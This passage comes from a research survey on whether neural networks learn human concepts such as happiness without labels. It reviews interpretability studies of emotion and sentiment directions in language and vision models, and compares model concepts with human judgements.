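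Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It never learned this well enough to calculate distances accurately, which it needed to do to calculate forces. Liu and Sanborn's team used ordinary numbers instead and added a little noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up.

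With these changes, what the network learned depended on how much history it could use. A network that used the last 100 positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network that used only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The network with the longer history made better long-range predictions, so predictive accuracy alone favoured Kepler's ellipse over Newton's force.

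Both are human concepts, and the network's design determined which one it learned. Something similar may be true of happiness, a word people use for both momentary mood and satisfaction with life. A model that predicts short messages could do well by tracking mood, whereas one that processes whole memoirs would also benefit from tracking satisfaction with life.

### One concept or many fragments

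A network can also rely on local rules even when its behaviour is perfect on every input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second to copy the first network's picture in the usual way, by adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the error.

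The pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. The first network's early layers are symmetrical, and changing one weight may open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, the symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it handles the two halves of the skull separately, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links the difference to how well networks keep old skills while learning new ones.

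A fractured concept of happiness might consist of one mechanism for children's delight, another for customers' satisfaction and a third for contentment in old age. An averaged vector would not reveal this. Suppose a model represents half of a set of happy stories with one direction and the other half with another at right angles to it. The average points halfway between them and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so a probe based on it would detect both kinds of story and researchers would mistake two concepts for one. The difference might matter only in a new kind of case that neither mechanism covers.

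The evidence that large language models are fractured is thin. Kumar and colleagues' clearest example comes from GPT-3, which correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but answered ten every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They acknowledge that such errors become harder to find in larger models, though they argue that the fractures could remain. Drawing one fixed picture, such as the skull, also puts little pressure on a network to reuse anything. The transformers that kept independent causes separate had to predict many combinations of those causes, as a model of human text does, so they are a better guide to language models than the skull network is. Neither experiment, however, involved a concept as loosely defined as happiness.

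### Images without captions

Systems that learn only from pictures provide a stricter test than language models of whether human categories emerge without being named.

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to encode each frame and rebuild it from the code, with a penalty for having too many units active at once. Training took three days on 1,000 computers. The researchers then searched for the single unit that best separated faces from other images.

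The network's best face-detecting unit classified 81.7 per cent of 37,000 test images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8 per cent, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74 per cent. When the team removed frames with detectable faces and trained the network again, its best unit scored only 72.5 per cent, so the higher accuracy depended on the faces in the training data. Another unit detected cat faces with 74.8 per cent accuracy. The result was striking because most researchers then thought a face detector needed labelled faces. But the team used labels to choose the best unit and its threshold, and the scores are modest by current standards.

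Later systems learn much more from pictures alone. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), from Meta, compares systems trained without captions to CLIP-style systems trained on the same images with captions. The caption-free systems kept improving as they grew to seven billion parameters, and they matched CLIP on a wide range of tests, including questions about images. Much of the advantage usually credited to language may come from the choice of images.

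Even without captions, images from the internet contain writing on signs, packaging and birthday banners. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) examines the relations between word meanings that vision systems learn from such writing. For example, a system could link the printed word "happy" with balloons and smiling people.

Systems trained without labels match people more closely on broad categories than on individual objects. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) found that the relations between object categories closely mirrored human ones. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) set a harder test by trying to match individual objects in a system's map of similarities to the same objects in a human map, without using their names. CLIP did best. Systems trained without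 labels or language failed, though they captured broad human categories to a modest degree. Such systems also learn some concepts that have no everyday name. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found many concepts in DINOv2, a vision system trained without captions, including "Elsewhere" concepts, which help to classify objects by a kind of negation.

For happiness, the closest visual category is probably a smile. *Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (Al-Zyoud and El Saddik, 2026) tested DINOv3, a later system of the same family, with no further training on faces. The model matched eyes, mouths and other regions between different people with 83.0 per cent accuracy, against 23.0 per cent for random matching, although a separate face model supplied the starting labels for the regions. A smiling mouth and a frowning one both count as mouths, so the test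 shows that DINOv3 represents the parts of an expression, but not that it represents the expression itself.

*AffectFlow-DINO* (2026) estimates eight facial expressions, along with valence and arousal, by training small additional networks on DINOv3's output using faces that people have labelled. This can show that DINOv3 retains information about expressions, but the additional networks may have learned from the labels which faces count as "happy". To find out whether DINOv3 makes that distinction itself, researchers would have to check whether happy faces form a group in its output before any labels are used. Even then, a category of smiles would not be a category of happy people, because people also smile out of politeness and cry with joy.

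### A concept without an answer key

An experimenter could generate stories from a hidden mood, just as Li and colleagues generated Othello games from a hidden board. Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar when they chose an emotion for each story in advance. Such a test can show whether a model tracks the mood the experimenter chose, but not whether the experimenter's definition matches what people mean by happiness. No rule settles whether the contented slaveholder is happy in the way that the rules of Othello settle the state of the board.

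The controlled experiments are more useful for predicting which distinctions a model is likely to keep. Networks can retain details that don't affect the next token if those details matter later, as the two-bit process shows. They also tend to merge cases that call for the same continuation, as the Othello models did with boards that allow the same moves. Tyre's figures act as if they are having fun but aren't conscious. In a story that never reveals this, distinguishing them from people who are enjoying themselves doesn't improve a model's predictions. But in many stories about robots and impostors, characters eventually discover the truth and react with horror. A model trained on those stories can predict them better if it distinguishes the two from the first hint onwards, though it would learn to do so only as well as the writers did.

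## How text models represent happiness

Researchers test how a language model represents emotion by comparing what they find inside it with people's ratings of emotion words, or with situations whose mood most readers would agree on. They rely on these comparisons because ordinary text has no known underlying state to check the model against, such as the board in a game. They found representations of general pleasantness first and only later looked for particular emotions such as happiness.

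### Pleasantness before happiness

In *The principals of meaning*, Hollis and Westbury (2016) studied skip-gram, a simple program that gives every word a list of numbers, called a word embedding, and adjusts the numbers until each word helps to predict its neighbours. The program receives no labels showing which words are pleasant, yet they found that it organises meaning mainly by emotional tone, as people did in Osgood's studies. They also cite work in which similar embeddings accurately predicted human ratings of valence and arousal. But each word has only one embedding, so "happy" has the same numbers in "she was happy" and "she was not happy".

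The network in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* read each review in order and updated 4,096 internal values, or units, after every byte, so it could take context into account. After training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to these values and noticed that one unit, later known as the sentiment neuron, corresponded to sentiment. Using a cutoff on that unit alone, they sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, slightly better than a strong earlier method that had learned from labelled reviews (91.87 per cent). All 4,096 units together scored 92.88 per cent, so the single unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

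The researchers did not establish why the network stored sentiment in one unit. They thought a review's sentiment probably helps to predict the rest of the review, and that the network's design may favour storing a feature this way. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to learn the exact sentiment of a review.

Sentiment in a review also differs from happiness. When the researchers fixed the unit at positive, the network wrote one review that praised a product for doing its job and mentioned keeping three in the kitchen in case a cord needed replacing. A customer who wrote this would approve of the product but could be in any mood.

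In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of base models. They put 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into a sentence about a film, and used five methods to find a direction that separated the two groups. One method used no labels and divided the activations into two clusters. In the first layer of a small GPT-2 model, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, where 1 means the same direction. A random direction had a similarity of about 0.02 or less. The researchers still gave the unlabelled method some help by choosing adjectives that differed mainly in sentiment.

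The model's representation of a word changed with its context, unlike a word embedding. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 negated phrases such as "don't doubt it". The representation of "doubt" started on the negative side but moved to the positive side after a few layers. Between 78 and 100 per cent of the negated words had switched sides by the tenth layer, depending on the method.

The models also stored sentiment at commas, which have no sentiment of their own. Deleting the sentiment direction from a model's activations removed 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews, and deleting it only at commas removed 36 per cent. The model therefore seems to store a summary of the preceding phrase at the comma.

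### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues went from a single scale of good and bad to 171 separate emotion words. Their method has three steps:

1. **Write the stories.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 stories in all. Every emotion had the same topics, so the "happy" stories could not all be about weddings.
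2. **Average and subtract.** The researchers averaged the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Subtracting the average for all 171 emotions from the average for one removes whatever the stories have in common.
3. **Remove confounds.** They ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions in which its activations varied. They took enough of these directions to account for half of that variation, and deleted them from every emotion vector.

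If p₁, p₂ and so on are the neutral directions, each with length 1 and at right angles to the others, the last step is:

cleaned vector = v − (v · p₁)p₁ − (v · p₂)p₂ − …

Suppose a raw "happy" vector is 3 units along a direction for pleasantness and 4 units along one for sentence length. If neutral dialogues vary mainly in sentence length, cleaning keeps the 3 and removes the 4. Cleaning would also remove any part of an emotion that lay along the sentence-length direction.

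Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to see how the emotions are arranged. The first component is the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most, and the second is the direction at right angles to the first along which they differ most. This calculation uses no human ratings. The researchers then compared the positions of 45 emotions with people's ratings of the same words. The first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

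Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so valence ratings account for about 66 per cent of the variation along the first component, and arousal ratings for 44 per cent along the second. Together, the two components capture only about two fifths of the variation among the emotion vectors, so most of the differences between the vectors lie along other dimensions.

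### When the wording gives little away

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 12 messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died after fourteen years, and in another, the user is drinking tea and watching the rain. The expected vectors, such as "sad" and "calm", stood out.

The researchers took these readings at the last token before Claude's reply. Readings at that point predict the reply's emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message (0.59). The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, including one about a break-in, presumably because Claude was about to respond kindly. So when a parent reports a child's first steps, the "happy" vector's activation may partly reflect the cheerful reply Claude is about to give.

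In the Tylenol test, the early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that changed. The "terrified" vector responded to the dangerous dose only in later layers, even on the user's own words. The user says they feel great, so here the vector reflects the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood.

Another pair of messages tests the "happy" vector directly. In both, a user who has been married for ten years is throwing a big anniversary party, described in exactly the same words. In one version things have been "really good" lately, and in the other they have been "really hard". In the early layers, the party activates the vector similarly in both versions. In the late layers, activation stays higher when the marriage is going well.

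Negation works much as it did in GPT-2. In the early layers, an emotion vector is active whether users say they feel the emotion or say they don't. By the late layers, its activation has dropped to almost zero when they say they don't, which makes sense because someone who isn't happy isn't necessarily sad.

Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that an emotion vector mainly represents the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the next one, rather than keeping a continuous record of anyone's mood. The model can still look back at earlier text to work out who is happy. In sentences about two people with different emotions, the vector for one person's emotion became active again when the text referred back to that person. The researchers then looked for a representation of a character's mood that lasts even when the mood is not relevant. They trained a probe on dialogues, including some in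 which characters hid their feelings, and it picked the right hidden emotion out of 15 in 76 per cent of cases. However, the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the dialogues.

### The same vectors in base models

Claude's vectors can't show what pretraining alone produces. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new ones from the same instructions. In a sample of 300 stories, 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion, and none contained the word for it.

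The first component of Gemma's vectors correlated at 0.72 with human valence ratings. Hollowell shuffled the emotion labels 5,000 times and never got a correlation as strong. Claude's correlation was higher, at 0.81, but the difference could be due to chance. With only 45 rated emotions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Gemma runs from 0.54 to 0.85.

The correlation with arousal was 0.67, almost the same as in Claude, but Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated. Hollowell required each axis to remain stable when the set of emotions or the layer changed, and arousal did not. It no longer corresponded to the second component when Hollowell recalculated the components from only the 45 rated emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. Before the 27th of the model's 46 layers, the correlation was weak and changed sign from layer to layer.

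*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared three sizes of Gemma 2, each as a base model and after tuning to follow instructions. Each model's name includes its approximate number of parameters in billions.

| Model | Valence, base | Valence, tuned | Arousal, base | Arousal, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
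| Gemma 2 9B | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.577 | 0.554 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.720 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.578 |

Tuning raised the correlation with valence (pleasantness) by only 0.05 to 0.06, well below the 0.15 that Hollowell had set in advance as the threshold for a meaningful change. So the valence axis mostly exists before anyone trains the model to be an assistant, which is good evidence that training on prediction alone can produce it. The 27B model gives the clearest evidence, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one.

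The first component also accounts for less of the variation among emotions in larger models. Its share fell from 31.6 per cent in the smallest base model to 26.7 per cent in the largest, while its correlation with valence barely changed. So larger models represent pleasantness about as clearly as smaller ones, but more of the differences between their emotion vectors lie in other directions.

Emotion vectors are arranged very similarly in models of different sizes. Hollowell fitted a rotation, with a change of scale, that mapped four fifths of the emotion vectors from the smallest base model to the largest, and used it to predict where the rest would land. Over five rounds, each of the 171 emotions landed nearest its own counterpart. But when the two models' vectors came from stories on different topics, the rotation matched about 88 per cent of the emotions correctly, and a simple comparison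 of the words in the stories did as well. The similar arrangement may therefore mean only that both models learned the same patterns of word use.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extended the work to two other models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Both had already been through instruction tuning, so they are evidence that the result generalises beyond Claude, and not that pretraining is enough. The best correlations with valence were 0.76 and 0.83, but they arose at different depths. In Apertus the correlation was near zero through the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B it peaked early and then collapsed, although the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little. Valence had probably stopped being the largest difference between the vectors without disappearing from them.

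One result from the Claude study has not been replicated in a base model. Hollowell gave the study's 12 messages, which convey emotions without naming them, to base Gemma 2 27B, and the expected emotion's vector was never the most active. Some vectors had high readings whatever the message. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average reading, the expected emotion was among the top 15 of 171 for all 12 messages. But Hollowell chose this correction after seeing the first result fail, and treats the corrected result only as a clue. The readings also came from the end of the user's message, where Claude's vectors had been less informative too. The evidence about individual emotions in base models is therefore mostly about how the vectors are arranged, and less about whether they respond to the right situations.

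### What the words alone can explain

Much of that arrangement is present before a model processes any context. Like skip-gram, a language model starts by looking up a fixed embedding for each token. Hollowell built emotion vectors from these embeddings alone, averaging them over each story and then applying the same subtraction and cleaning. The first component's correlation with valence was still 0.48 for base Gemma 2 27B, and it ranged from 0.48 to 0.51 across all six Gemma models.

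This baseline averages word vectors and ignores word order. A story about happiness can avoid the word "happy" and still contain "laughed", "grinned" and "sunshine". Part of the 0.72 correlation found deeper in the model therefore requires no understanding of the story, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks. Based on squared correlations, valence accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation along the first component at the start of the model and about 52 per cent two thirds of the way through, so processing the text in order more than doubles the share.

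The embeddings are a reason not to treat a valence axis as proof that a model understands situations. They are still consistent with models learning about emotion without labels, because the model learned the embeddings by predicting text too. Better evidence for understanding comes from tests that keep the wording almost constant, such as the anniversary party test in Claude and the negated phrases test in GPT-2. Only the GPT-2 test used a base model, and it measured sentiment rather than happiness.

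The correlation of 0.48 also depends on the cleaning step. Without that step, it was 0.38 in the 27B models and close to zero in the smaller models, perhaps because word frequency and similar properties dominated the first component in the smaller models.

Unlike valence, arousal had a correlation of only 0.18 in the embeddings of base Gemma 2 27B, compared with 0.67 deeper in the model. Hollowell reports that Hollis and Westbury also found valence but not arousal among the leading dimensions of skip-gram. One possible explanation is that single words indicate whether a scene is pleasant, while its intensity depends more on what happens. Hollowell considered this explanation but had no test that could settle it.

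### Whose stories and whose words

Claude, a post-trained model, wrote the stories for both of Hollowell's studies, so the vectors show how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it. That portrayal may be more stereotyped than emotion in ordinary writing. To test whether the choice of writer matters, van der Ben and colleagues had Gemma and Apertus each write a set of stories, then ran both models on both sets. Both models represented valence with either set. The correlation with arousal reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's, whichever model processed them.

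Studies of human writing also find that models arrange their representations by emotion. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, derived emotion directions from neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, and compared them with directions from human-written texts, including tweets, German plays and Hindi short stories. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, both for English and for other languages. However, probes restricted to the directions from the rewritten sentences identified the emotion in only 47 per cent of the English passages and 40 per cent of the others. The average direction for an emotion seems to carry over well to human writing, but it often fails to identify the emotion in a single passage.

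Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to classify Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. They then measured how easily a simple classifier could separate the models' activations for each pair of emotions, and made maps that placed hard-to-separate emotions close together. The maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. But they included only comments that the models had classified correctly, 19.4 per cent for Gemma and 13.7 per cent for Mistral, which favours cases where the models and people already agree.

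A further objection is that the researchers supplied the emotion words. Subtracting one average from another always gives a vector, even if the label corresponds to nothing in the model. Splitting the stories at random and calling half of them "blickety" would produce a "blickety" vector. The important test is whether a vector also works on material that wasn't used to build it, as Claude's "happy" vector did with the anniversary party.

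The valence axis and the sentiment neuron are both less open to this objection. The analysis that found the axis used no labels for which emotions were pleasant, and the neuron was already a single unit of the network before anyone looked for it. Still, a list of English emotion words can't show whether a model also divides up feelings in ways that English has no words for. Wentworth's claim allows for this, since it requires only that the human concept be among those the model has.

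### Odd peaks and fragile methods

Hollowell ran base Gemma 2 27B on 47,274 documents and chat logs and looked for the single token at which each emotion vector was most active. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". Of the top 20 documents for each vector, 148 in total contained the vector's own emotion word, but the peak fell on that word in only 9 of them. Most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, including a patent for a combustion engine that appeared for both vectors.

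The emotion vectors peaked on uninformative tokens 51.5 per cent of the time, but random directions did so 66 per cent of the time, so part of this pattern is not specific to emotion. Many of the peaks on numbers came from chat logs in which placeholders had replaced people's names. For example, the highest reading fell on the digit in "NAME_1" just before the word "overjoyed". These peaks may be accidents of formatting, or the model may store a summary at those tokens, as GPT-2 and Pythia do at commas and names. Deleting the emotion directions there and measuring the effect would help to decide between these explanations, but Hollowell did not do this.

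The vectors work better on whole passages. Hollowell took the 723 documents that activated the vectors most and checked which emotions tended to be active on the same tokens. This pattern had a correlation of 0.91 with the similarities between the vectors. The arrangement therefore also appears outside Claude's stories, although the token with the highest reading is often a bad place to look for the emotion.

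Small choices of method can greatly change the results. Hollowell cites a 2026 study by Jihoon Jeong in which differences in implementation reduced the agreement between studies to almost none, a correlation of 0.02 or 0.03. Hollowell's own results include a milder case. In the smallest Gemma model, the point two thirds of the way through falls between layers 17 and 18. In the base version, the correlation with arousal is 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18, so rounding up instead of down would remove nearly all of the apparent improvement with model size. The valence result is more robust, since it held when the model, story author and set of emotions were changed.

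The method also assumes that emotions correspond to straight directions, but Choi and Weber found some curvature. Their maps form a V, with neutral at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms, probably because emotions tend to be more intense the more pleasant or unpleasant they are. In Gemma, the distance between two emotions along the curve was mostly 1.0 to 1.8 times the straight-line distance. Choi and Weber call the space "almost Euclidean", so straight directions remain a good approximation.

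*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related doubt that a single direction may not capture all of sentiment. It compares positive and negative descriptions of the same events to see whether the difference between them changes with how the sentiment is used. If the difference does change, an averaged vector for "happy" could blend several related directions, much as it would if the concept were fractured.

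### From pleasantness to happiness

A valence axis matches the meaning of "happy" more closely than that of most other emotion words. Russell's students placed "happy" only 7.8° from pure pleasure, so a model that represents pleasantness has a large part of what the word means as a description of mood. But pleasantness also covers much that isn't happiness. The words at the pleasant end of base Gemma's axis include "optimistic", "cheerful" and "kind", and a kind person can be miserable. A model with only this axis could not distinguish a happy character from a kind one, or either from a satisfactory product.

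Base Gemma separates joy from other pleasant states. Its vector for "joyful" is closest to "happy", with a cosine similarity of 0.977, followed by "delighted" and "jubilant". When Hollowell sorted the 171 vectors into ten families, words for exuberant joy formed one of the most stable groups, which closely matched a group in Claude. Contentment fell into a different family, alongside hope. However, Hollowell's baseline shows that word choice alone would produce some of this grouping.

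The specific concept of happiness seems closer to excitement than to satisfaction with life. Researchers can multiply an emotion vector by the model's output weights to see which words it makes more likely. In Claude, the top three words for "happy" are "excited", "excitement" and "exciting". In base Gemma, the list also starts with "excited", followed by "joy" and "happiness". This may partly reflect the stories used to produce the vectors, since a single paragraph about a character's feelings can describe a moment of delight more easily than years of contentment. Stories about people looking back on their lives might produce a different "happy" vector from the same model.

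Distinctions between closely related emotions are harder to find in ordinary text. Eight of the ten vectors Hollowell examined in the joy family peaked at the same token of the same chat log. Similar readings therefore can't show which of several closely related concepts the model is using. The overlap would not count for much on its own, since people also use "happy" and "joyful" almost interchangeably.

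It is harder to tell whose happiness a vector reflects. In the Tylenol test, the "terrified" vector was active because the situation was dangerous, even though the user felt great. A story about Simon, the contented slaveholder, could produce a similar mismatch. If the "happy" vector were less active for Simon than for Bernard the doctor, the model might be treating morality as part of happiness, as a minority of people do. It might equally be responding to the grimness of slavery while still representing Simon as perfectly happy. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to vary Simon's feelings and the story's tone separately, and ask the model whether Simon is happy.

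## How closely model concepts match human judgements

The most direct way to find out whether a model thinks someone is happy is to ask it. Many studies do this, giving models and people the same task and measuring how well their answers agree. A score means little by itself because people don't fully agree with one another either, so researchers often estimate a human ceiling, which is roughly how well one group of people could predict another group's answers.

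### Rating words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini with two large collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as valence and arousal. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each sense and through movements of each part of the body. The researchers asked the models how "human beings" experience each word, because the models kept replying that they had no body.

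All four models came fairly close to people on valence, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.93. GPT-4 did much worse on arousal, but so did people when the researchers compared one collection of human ratings with another:

| Ratings compared | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Two collections of human ratings | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 and the first collection | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 and the second collection | 0.88 | 0.43 |

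Much of the apparent weakness on arousal therefore comes from the human ratings. This may also help explain why researchers find arousal harder than valence to locate inside models.

On valence, each model agreed with individual people slightly better, on average, than those people agreed with one another. A model can do this by learning only the average opinion, so the result isn't superhuman. Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared judgement with some personal variation, and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.64. The shared judgement would then correlate with each person's ratings at √0.64 = 0.80, so a model that had learned it would agree with each person better than other people do.

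Models' agreement with people was much weaker for the senses than for qualities such as valence, and weakest for movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues counted the comparisons in which a model's agreement with people was not detectably lower than people's agreement with one another. They found this in 16 of 28 comparisons for qualities such as valence, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

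These results, like those from Osgood's semantic differential, concern what a word suggests. A model could therefore match human judgements of the word "happy" and still misjudge which people are happy.

### Predicting ratings from a model's features

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked inside two models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, for the information behind such ratings. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is called a feature, and researchers hope each one has a single meaning that people can recognise.

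Wu and colleagues started with words that people associate with each of 26 emotions, such as joy. For each emotion, they kept up to ten words whose features most resembled those of the emotion word, and pooled every feature that these words activated. They did this separately in English and Chinese, then kept the features that appeared in both languages.

The features were tested against human ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. A program was trained to predict the ratings from the features using four fifths of the words, then tested on the rest. The features common to both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full set did, and better than features outside both emotion sets. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. A program trained on one language could also predict ratings in the other, but less accurately.

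The method makes the features seem more specific to emotion than they are. In one version for Gemma, the English emotion set contained 8,249 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features, or just over half. Features outside the set may also have done worse partly because few words of any kind activate them. Since the program learned from thousands of human ratings, its success doesn't show that the model itself uses this information to judge emotion.

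The 26 emotions included joy, satisfaction, calmness and excitement, but not happiness. However, the Chinese label for joy, *kuàilè*, is also an everyday word for "happy". Both models had been tuned to follow instructions, so the study can't show what they learned from prediction alone.

### Choosing the odd one out

Each rating covers a single word. The odd-one-out task tests how concepts relate, by having participants pick which of three things is least like the other two. Given a cat, a tiger and a sofa, one person might pick the sofa because it isn't alive, and another the tiger because it doesn't belong in a house. Many such choices reveal patterns in what people pay attention to.

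Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, started with 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people had made about 1,854 objects. They collected a similar number from GPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw pictures. For each of the three sets of choices, they then gave every object a list of 66 numbers, fitted so that this sum predicts which objects go together:

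similarity of objects x and y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₆₆y₆₆

Each position in the list is a dimension, and most were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related". Each model had 66 dimensions, and 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. This threshold is generous, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16 per cent of their variation. People relied more on colour and shape, while the models made finer divisions by kind, such as separating vegetables from fruit.

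Both of those models had been post-trained. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of Wentworth's claim because it used only base models. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B a definition, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, the model produced the exact word 89 per cent of the time. They took the model's activations after each definition as its representation of the concept, and used them to predict people's odd-one-out choices.

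| Method | Human choices predicted | Share of the way from chance to the human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 0% |
| FastText, a simple word embedding | 43.5% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.4% | 56% |
| Human ceiling | 67.7% | 100% |

Llama's representations also placed objects in the categories people use, such as food or animals, with 90.6 per cent accuracy. Its odd-one-out predictions were worst when people had based their choices on colour or texture, which text describes poorly. Training on prediction alone produced an organisation of object concepts much like the human one, though not identical. The weakness with colour and texture does not apply to happiness, but happiness lacks the clear examples that make "spoon" easy to learn.

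Training models on human judgements brings their concepts closer to people's. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a vision model trained on people's odd-one-out choices agreed with people 61.7 per cent of the time, where the maximum possible was 66.7 per cent. Other vision models improved by 21 to 74 per cent when they learned from it. They probably already represented much of what people notice, but gave it different weight.

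How closely a model matches human judgements also depends on the kind of label. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compares vision networks with the same design, images and random starting points. Networks trained on a language model's representations matched people's similarity judgements better than networks trained on category labels. Category labels treat every category as separate, so they may discard similarities between categories. Labelling scenes only "happy" or "not happy" could also lose information, since a contented afternoon and a narrow escape would get the same label.

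Newer models tend to match human judgements more closely than older ones, but not always. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared models' similarity ratings for every pair among 67 concepts with those of eight people. GPT-5-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.776 with the human ratings and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.765, compared with 0.456 for GPT-3.5. The larger GPT-5.2 reached only 0.706. GloVe, a word embedding that predates large language models, scored 0.643, so simple patterns of word use account for a good deal of the agreement.

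GPT-5-mini matched people better on pairs from the same category, such as a cow and a goat, than on pairs from different categories, such as a cow and a phone (0.859 versus 0.626). The best models tended to rate all pairs from different categories as almost completely unrelated, while people rated some as more related than others.

Ogg and colleagues also ran each model 24 times under different names, such as "Ms. Olson", to simulate a group of participants. No model reproduced the variation between real people. This matters more for happiness than for cows, because most people call a contented wrongdoer happy and a minority don't. If a model gave every simulated participant the majority's concept, its answers would not show that disagreement.

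Systems that only turn text and images into embeddings agree with people less often. *Aligned Machine* (2026) reports that these systems agreed with people on 58.5 to 63.5 per cent of image comparisons, and some fell below 50 per cent on text comparisons. With only 100 comparisons of each type, chance could shift any of these figures by about ten percentage points.

### Defining a concept and using it

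A model can identify which features matter to people without using them as people do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested this with 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They gave each model an abstract word and asked what properties, situations or associations came to mind. Then they sorted the answers into types, such as feelings, social situations and verbal associations, and checked whether models and people used each type for the same words. In a separate task, models rated how strongly nouns related to 14 qualities, including emotion and morality.

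| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Free listing, 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Free listing, 236 abstract words, half of them about emotion | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 qualities | 0.76 | 0.89 |

When listing freely, the models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer feelings and other inner states. Larger models matched people more closely than smaller ones on the rating task, but not on this one. In the first experiment, people responded to German words and the models to English translations, but the second experiment gave a similar result without this language difference.

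Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover the features people care about when asked, but do not use them as people do without being prompted. Their task partly measures style, since an assistant trained to be informative may list facts where a person would mention a feeling. The gap still matters for Tyre's proposal, because what a model attends to without prompting affects what it learns from examples.

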